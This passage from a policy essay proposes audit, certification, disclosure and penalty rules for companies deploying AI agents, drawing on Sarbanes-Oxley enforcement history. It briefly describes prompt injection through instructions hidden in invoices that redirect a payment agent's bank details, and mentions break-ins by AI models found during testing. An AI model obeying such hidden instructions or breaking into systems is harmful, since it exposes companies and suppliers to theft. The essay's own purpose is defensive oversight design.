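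Ordinary programs and people are more promising as second checkers. Instructions hidden in an invoice can't affect a program that only compares each payment with bank details the supplier confirmed separately, because the program doesn't interpret the invoice. A person can repeat some of the remaining checks without seeing the AI auditor's answer. People and models may still make mistakes on the same invoices, so their errors may not be fully independent either.

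The examiner should therefore name in the opinion the models used, and identify the conclusions that depend on a model from the same family as the agent's. Ghanem and Al-Bander would also grade every audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, how many technical components it shares with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest of these grades would apply to the whole audit. That rule is sensible when one failure makes the whole audit unreliable, since even an unbiased auditor will be wrong if the logs are forged. For the manufacturer, a separate grade for each finding would be more informative, because the test of the payment limit may not involve a model at all.

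### Who should choose and pay

Suppose an examiner charges the manufacturer $240,000 a year and expects to keep it as a client for ten years. If an adverse opinion raises the chance of immediately losing the client by 30 percentage points, giving one costs the examiner $720,000 in expected fees. An inspector with a 5 percent chance of catching a false opinion would need to threaten the examiner with a loss of more than $14.4 million to outweigh those fees, so it may be easier to remove the financial incentive to give a false opinion.

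| Arrangement | Who chooses the examiner | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-paid | The company | The company | An examiner may be lenient to keep the client |
| Pooled | The fund that collects the money | All covered companies, through a levy | A badly run fund affects every examination |
| Insurer-paid | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | The insurer has little reason to prevent losses it doesn't cover |
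| State-assigned | A regulator, by lottery | The company, at a fixed fee | The examiner may not know the business |

Having the company pay its auditor has advantages. The manufacturer can choose someone who understands its payment software, and an examiner who stays for years learns where the problems usually are. This arrangement would also be the quickest to start, and *Frontier AI Auditing* says other ways of paying should be explored urgently but does not present a settled plan for them.

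A pool removes the direct payment, but it works only if companies also lose the choice of examiner. If the manufacturer could still choose, examiners would compete to please it even if a fund paid them. Congress already uses a pool for the PCAOB, which public companies fund through a fee based on their market value, but it did not create one to pay auditors. For AI agents, the fee could depend on what a company's agents are permitted to do. In the invented example, the fund would need about $1.2 billion a year to cover 5,000 deployers.

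Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate examinations, but only up to the limit of the policy. Suppose the payroll firm has $5 million of cover, and an examination would cut the yearly chance of losing a $40 million payday from 2 to 1 percent. The examination prevents $400,000 of expected losses but saves the insurer only $50,000, so the insurer would not pay $64,000 for it. Insurers may also exclude AI from their policies. *Frontier AI Auditing* asks governments to rule quickly on insurers' requests to do so.

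Having the state assign examiners is closest to what worked in Gujarat, and it would suit deployers best because they would be numerous and have similar controls. A regulator could draw examiners by lottery from those qualified in the relevant field, fix their fees and keep each one in place for three years so that experience isn't wasted. The fee would have to cover the work required, or examiners would save money by testing less. A lottery would achieve little for the few developers of the most capable models, because only a handful of firms might be able to examine them. For those developers, public inspectors should repeat more of the tests.

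### Internal audit

An outside examiner visits for a few weeks or months, while a company's internal auditors are there all year. Schuett uses "internal audit" to mean a team that is separate from senior management and reports directly to the board, though people often use the term for any audit a company does on itself.

Under the model Schuett recommends, the staff who build or run a product are responsible for its risks. Specialists in areas such as security and compliance both support and challenge them. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs, and outside auditors provide a further check. Schuett expects internal audit at an AI developer to find ineffective safety practices, give the board a more accurate picture and offer employees a place to report concerns.

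This could help with problems that an annual examination would miss. In the earlier case of a payment limit lifted over a weekend, an internal auditor who received the alert could call a director before Monday.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows work down, depends on the skill of its staff and can fall under senior managers' control. Internal auditors also have more to lose than an outside firm, since the company pays their whole salary. The board should therefore decide the chief internal auditor's pay and dismissal, and the outside examiner should be able to read the department's reports and speak to its staff without managers present. A company with twelve employees can't support an internal audit department, but it could send the same alerts to its bank or outside examiner.

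## Assigning signatures, disclosure and penalties

Executives often learn about a weakness in their company's controls before any outside examiner does. US law requires the chief executive and finance chief to certify their company's accounts and controls, and an executive who knowingly signs a false certification can go to prison. Prosecutors have seldom brought such charges. Companies that disclosed weak controls before a restatement have also tended to fare worse afterwards than companies that kept quiet, so a regime for AI agents would have to ensure that companies fare better by reporting weaknesses than by hiding them.

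### What executives sign

Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, in *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify every quarterly and annual report. Each certifies that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood and presents the company's finances fairly. They also accept responsibility for the internal controls and state that they have evaluated them. They must have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about all significant deficiencies in the controls, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by staff with a significant role in the controls.

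Section 906 requires a second, shorter statement that carries criminal penalties. Under Title 18 of the U.S. Code, an executive who signs it knowing that the report doesn't meet the section's requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If the executive does so "willfully", the maximums rise to 20 years and $5 million. The section doesn't define "willfully", which in criminal law often means that the person knew the act was illegal.

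Both criminal penalties require proof of what the executive knew. If the manufacturer's finance chief signs accounts that include a large invented order, prosecutors must prove that the finance chief knew the order was false. A finance chief who never asked why sales jumped in the last week of the quarter may have been careless, but carelessness isn't a crime under Section 906. The SEC can, however, bring a civil case for a careless certification under Section 302.

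### The trial of Richard Scrushy

Richard Scrushy, founder of the rehabilitation hospital chain HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Act. Five former finance chiefs testified against him in the case, which concerned a $2.7 billion accounting fraud (CNN/Money, 2005). Prosecutors began with 85 counts in November 2003 and cut them to 58 the following September, while adding charges of perjury and obstruction of justice (The Seattle Times, *Timeline of case against former HealthSouth CEO Scrushy*, 2005). Thirty-six counts remained when the jury gave its verdict.

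Observers had considered the case against former HealthSouth CEO Scrushy among the strongest against any chief executive, according to CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted*. Fifteen former HealthSouth executives had pleaded guilty. Scrushy did not testify, and the defence blamed the fraud on aides, including all five finance chiefs (Alabama Public Radio, *Scrushy found not guilty*, 2005). On June 28, 2005, after 21 days of deliberation, the jury acquitted him on every count.

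The false-certification charge did not make it easier to convict Scrushy. Timothy Hoeffner, a securities litigator quoted in The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*, pointed out that if jurors had decided Scrushy knew of the fraud, they would also have found him guilty on the certification charge. Without that finding, the fraud and certification charges both failed. Another litigator blamed the number of charges, which left the jury with a 37-page verdict form. The acquittal is therefore weak evidence about Section 906 itself, but it shows how hard it can be to prove what an executive knew, even when close colleagues testify that he knew.

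Scrushy fared worse in civil cases, which require less proof. He settled the SEC's fraud claims for $81 million in 2007, and a court held him liable for $2.88 billion in 2009, according to JURIST's *Former HealthSouth CEO found liable for $2.88 billion* (2009).

### How rarely anyone enforces the signature

By the Act's tenth anniversary, prosecutors had charged only a handful of people over false certifications, while the SEC had cited the certification rules in more than 200 civil cases. Insurance Journal (2012) attributes the small number of criminal cases to companies insulating their top executives from blame and to prosecutors often preferring familiar charges such as fraud.

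The number of civil cases overstates how strongly the SEC enforces certification. Steinberg and Steinberg (2025) found in *Unflexed Muscle* that the SEC usually adds a certification claim to a larger case and almost never brings one against executives of S&P 500 companies. Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog counts fewer than two dozen certification actions against chief executives and finance chiefs from 2020 to 2024, while the SEC brought 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal 2023 alone. The SEC has never brought a case solely over a negligent certification, and it has apparently brought only one solely over a knowingly false certification.

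Shareholders have tried to use inaccurate certifications as evidence that executives intended to deceive, but Carter Ledyard's *SOX302 Certifications* (2020) describes those attempts as unsuccessful.

There may also be few cases because the threat works, since an executive who fears prison may ask harder questions before signing. The research on this is inconclusive. Coates and Srinivasan cite one study that found that investors reacted to the first certifications and another that found no reaction.

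Legal duties may protect the executives subject to them. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore (2022), in *The Certification Effect of New Legislation*, studied restatements from 1997 to 2006. After the Act passed, companies subject to Section 404 became 26 percent less likely to replace their chief executive following a restatement, while exempt companies became 45 percent more likely to do so. They suggest that complying with a strict law makes a company look respectable, so it has less need to fire someone for the sake of appearances. But their "after" period starts in July 2002, more than two years before Section 404 took effect, so some of these companies had no controls report yet. Executives at exempt companies also sign under Section 302, so the result concerns Section 404 more than the signature.

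### The sign-offs underneath

A chief executive can't personally check thousands of transactions, so most large companies ask lower-level managers to sign their own statements, called sub-certifications. The Act doesn't require them. The accounting firm EY and the Society for Corporate Governance surveyed 102 public companies about the practice (EY's *How sub-certification can strengthen disclosure governance*). Ervine (2026) reports in *Sub-Certifications Are a Common Practice with Significant Variation* that 92 percent collect sub-certifications every quarter and 84 percent collect them from more than 11 employees.

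These chains could bring knowledge up to the person who signs. A warehouse manager knows whether staff counted the stock, and asking directly may bring out information that nobody would have volunteered. A named signer also finds it harder to claim later that they were following orders.

The survey suggests that many companies don't design their chains to do this. Of those that use sub-certifications, 68 percent send the same form to every department and level. Most send it after the quarter has ended, when there is little time to fix anything, and 44 percent keep the process separate from the committee that decides what the company discloses. Stephen Poss, a lawyer quoted in Compliance Week, said some executives believe that having signed sub-certifications entitles them to sign their own certifications.

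A sign-off can also discourage people from speaking up. Lowe, Pope and Samuels (2015), in *An Examination of Financial Sub-certification and Timing of Fraud Discovery*, ran an experiment about employees who discover a superior's fraud. When the superior had signed a sub-certification denying any fraud, participants felt less personal responsibility and were less willing to report it. The experiment measured stated intentions, which may differ from behaviour at work. *Subcertification and Relationship Quality* found that once subordinates had to sign, those who got on well with their boss worked less hard, while those with a poor relationship worked harder.

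A general form probably does more to spread blame than to share knowledge. For AI agents, each person should sign only for facts within their own work. The engineer who maintains the manufacturer's payment limit could state that the software rejected a test payment above $50,000 every morning of the quarter, except on any mornings listed, and attach the log. An executive who receives that list can't easily deny knowing about the failures on it. Staff should also be able to report problems without going through the managers who signed.

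### Penalties for admitting a weakness

*Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) examined whether companies that restated their accounts suffered for having failed to report weak controls. The study allowed for the size and length of the misstatement and the share price reaction, among other factors. The American Accounting Association, its publisher, gives these results for the 134 companies that had reported a weakness beforehand, compared with the 525 that had not.

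| Consequence | How much more likely after an earlier warning |
|---|---|
| SEC enforcement action | About 6% |
| Class action lawsuit | 5–10% |
| New chief executive or finance chief within a year | 15–26% |
| New auditor | 6–9% |

The evidence on SEC action is weaker than the rest, but the pattern held even among restatements with signs of deliberate misreporting, where one would most expect punishment for silence.

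The likely reason is that an earlier warning proves what managers knew. A manager who reported in March that the company's stock counts were unreliable can't claim in November that the false inventory figure came as a surprise, but a manager who reported nothing can. An executive who understands this has a reason not to look hard for problems, because the law punishes executives for what they knew, and they learn nothing from a control they don't test. Section 302 requires executives to evaluate their controls, but a shallow evaluation is hard to distinguish from a thorough one that found nothing.

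The result doesn't prove that companies are better off overall hiding a weakness, because the study includes only companies that restated their accounts. A company that reports a weakness may fix it and never need to restate, which would keep it out of the study.

| | Companies that restate | Share of those penalised | Companies penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported the weakness | 100 | 30% | 30 |
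| Hid it | 200 | 25% | 50 |

A researcher who looked only at restatements would conclude that companies were punished for reporting weak controls, even though hiding them was riskier. Some of the 525 companies that reported no weaknesses may also have had none to report, since only 314 of them later acknowledged that their controls had been weak.

### What disclosure achieves

Disclosure also informs outsiders and can push companies to fix their controls. Coates and Srinivasan review studies in which share prices fell by 0.95 percent on average when companies disclosed a material weakness. The return investors demanded rose by 0.93 percentage points around the first disclosure and dropped by 1.51 points after companies fixed the problem. For a company with $100 million of equity, a drop of 1.51 points is worth about $1.5 million a year, which could pay for substantial repairs.

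Of 733 companies that disclosed a material weakness in the three years to 2006, 59 percent had fixed it within a year. But 30 percent were still disclosing the same weakness after three years, so pressure from investors isn't always enough. Nobody knows how quickly companies fix the weaknesses they hide, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the repair was due to disclosure.

In January 2019 the SEC penalised four companies that had reported material weaknesses for seven to ten consecutive years. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Announces Enforcement Cases on Public Company Internal Controls* (2019) points out that the SEC didn't accuse any of them of making a false statement. An SEC official quoted by Cooley PubCo (2019) said that companies "cannot hide behind disclosures". The fines ranged from $35,000 to $200,000, according to WilmerHale's *Recent Enforcement Actions Underscore Importance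 of Timely Remediating Material Weaknesses in ICFR* (2019). Spread over seven years, even the largest fine comes to less than $29,000 a year, which is probably less than it would cost to fix many such weaknesses.

Such cases are unusual. Audit Analytics' *SEC Enforcement Targets Ineffective Controls* looked at 930 SEC accounting and auditing releases from 1999 to January 2019 that cited control problems. Only 37 of their summaries used the term "material weakness".

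### What someone can sign for when an agent acts

The manufacturer's chief executive can find out which agents the company runs, what each is allowed to do, who can change those limits and which tests failed. But there may be no one who can explain why the payment agent chose a particular bank account or predict how it will handle the next invoice. Li expects agents to weaken certification for this reason.

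Executives sign for the controls around their clerks even though they cannot see into the clerks' minds. They could sign for the controls around AI agents in much the same way. Requiring an executive to certify that an agent will never misbehave would be unreasonable, and people would either refuse to sign or stop taking the certification seriously.

But a signature that covers only controls can be truthful even when the agent causes harm. An agent with permission to delete old customer records might misread a date format and delete current ones. If every control worked as designed, the executive's signature was truthful, but the customers still lost their data. Their right to compensation should therefore not depend on proving that the signature was false.

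The signature should also cover the decision to give an agent its permissions. If an agent can delete records without approval or a backup, somebody allowed that, and that person can explain the decision even if nobody can explain what the agent did. The signers could list the most dangerous permissions they approved, the incidents they know about, and any agents whose actions the company can't reconstruct. Otherwise a company could keep poor logs and then claim it didn't know what its agents had done.

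The cybersecurity rule from New York's financial regulator is a useful model. Each year a company files either a certification that it materially complied or an acknowledgment that it didn't. The acknowledgment must identify every requirement the company failed to meet, describe how far it fell short, and either give a timetable for repairs or confirm that they are complete, according to Big I New York. The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer both sign (JD Supra's *Are You Ready for It?*).

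For agents, the second signer could be whoever is in charge of their permissions, since a finance chief may know little about them. If executives can file either a certification or an acknowledgment, one with bad news doesn't have to choose between certifying falsely and filing nothing. Filing an acknowledgment is still risky, though, because it gives the regulator written evidence of a violation.

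### Telling the public without helping attackers

In financial reporting, disclosure already depends on the audience. Under Section 302, companies report significant deficiencies to their auditors and audit committee, while the public normally learns only of material weaknesses. Publishing material weaknesses is fairly safe, because an outsider can do little with the knowledge that a company reconciles its accounts badly.

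A weakness in an agent can be much more useful to an outsider. If the manufacturer announced that its payment agent accepts new bank details from any invoice in a certain layout, thieves could send such invoices the same day. Even a vague statement that the agent is vulnerable to hidden instructions might lead people to try them.

Keeping everything confidential also has dangers. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors never saw the Federal Reserve's poor rating of how the bank was run. Pressure from investors and customers also seems to have prompted some repairs to controls under Section 404, and secrecy would remove that pressure.

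A regulator could divide the information for the manufacturer's flaw like this:

| Who receives it | When | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator and examiner | Within a few days | The invoice layout, how to reproduce the fault, and what the company has done to contain it |
| Suppliers at risk | Within a few days | That they should confirm any change of bank details by telephone |
| The public | In the next quarterly summary | One open material weakness in payments, the largest possible loss, how long it has been open and when repairs are due |
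| The public | After the repair, or after a fixed deadline | The cause and the technical details |

Without the deadline, a company could keep the details secret by never finishing the repair. Software security researchers similarly often give a vendor about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. The regulator would need the power to extend the deadline when publication would put people in danger, and should announce each extension. Its records of unrepaired flaws would be a target for hackers, so it should collect only the detail it needs and delete it after the repair.

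### When reporting pays

A regulator could fine a company for having a weakness, for concealing one or for failing to fix one. These fines affect the decision to report differently. Let R be what reporting costs the company in lost business and extra scrutiny, W the fine for having the weakness, C the fine for concealing it, and d the chance that someone discovers a concealed weakness. Reporting is cheaper if:

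R + W < d × (W + C)

Assume that reporting costs the manufacturer $400,000. The table shows how large the fine for concealment must be before reporting pays.

| Fine for having the weakness | Chance of discovery | Concealment fine must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $4 million |
| None | 25% | $1.6 million |
| $1 million | 10% | $13 million |
| $1 million | 25% | $4.6 million |

Fining companies simply for having a weakness strongly discourages them from reporting it, because a company that reports is certain to pay, while one that stays silent will probably escape the fine. Such fines would also discourage searches like the one that uncovered the break-ins by Anthropic's models. A regulator should therefore not fine a company for a weakness that it finds and reports promptly. The company would still have to fix the weakness and compensate anyone harmed by it, so it would keep some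 incentive to prevent weaknesses.

More frequent inspection deters concealment about as much as heavier fines do. Raising the chance of discovery from 10 to 25 percent cuts the fine needed to deter concealment by at least 60 percent, for example from $4 million to $1.6 million, and a court is more likely to impose the smaller fine.

A fine for failing to fix a weakness could be $20,000 a day, starting 60 days after the company learns of the problem. A company that reported the weakness and fixed it within 60 days would pay no fine. One that hid the weakness and left it unfixed for a year would owe $6.1 million if someone then discovered it. With a 10 percent chance of discovery, the expected fine would be $610,000, which is more than the $400,000 cost of reporting. A company could avoid the daily fine by secretly fixing the weakness within 60 days, so the regulator would still need a separate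 fine for concealment. The regulator should also grant extensions for difficult repairs, or companies that expected to miss the deadline would have a reason to hide the problem.

None of these fines applies to a company that avoids testing, because it conceals nothing it knows about. Say there is a 25 percent chance that testing would reveal a weakness. Testing then costs the manufacturer an average of $100,000 in reporting costs, plus the price of the tests. If the law requires specific tests and inspectors have an 80 percent chance of noticing when a company skips them, a $125,000 fine would, on average, offset the reporting costs, and a somewhat larger one would also offset the price of the tests. The regulator could impose the fine without proving what anyone knew, because the log would show no payments for the tests.

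Shareholders bear the cost of fines on a company, so the executives who sign should face personal penalties too. Prison should remain possible for those who knowingly lie, but the record of Section 906 suggests that it will be rare. Section 304 of the Act offers a more practical penalty. If misconduct leads to a restatement, the chief executive and finance chief must repay the bonuses and share-sale profits they received in the year after the false report, and the text doesn't explicitly require the misconduct to be their own.

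A law on AI agents could make the executives who sign repay a year's bonus if their company concealed a weakness or skipped required tests. It should not take the bonus merely because examiners found a weakness, since the executives would then have a personal reason to keep examiners from finding any.
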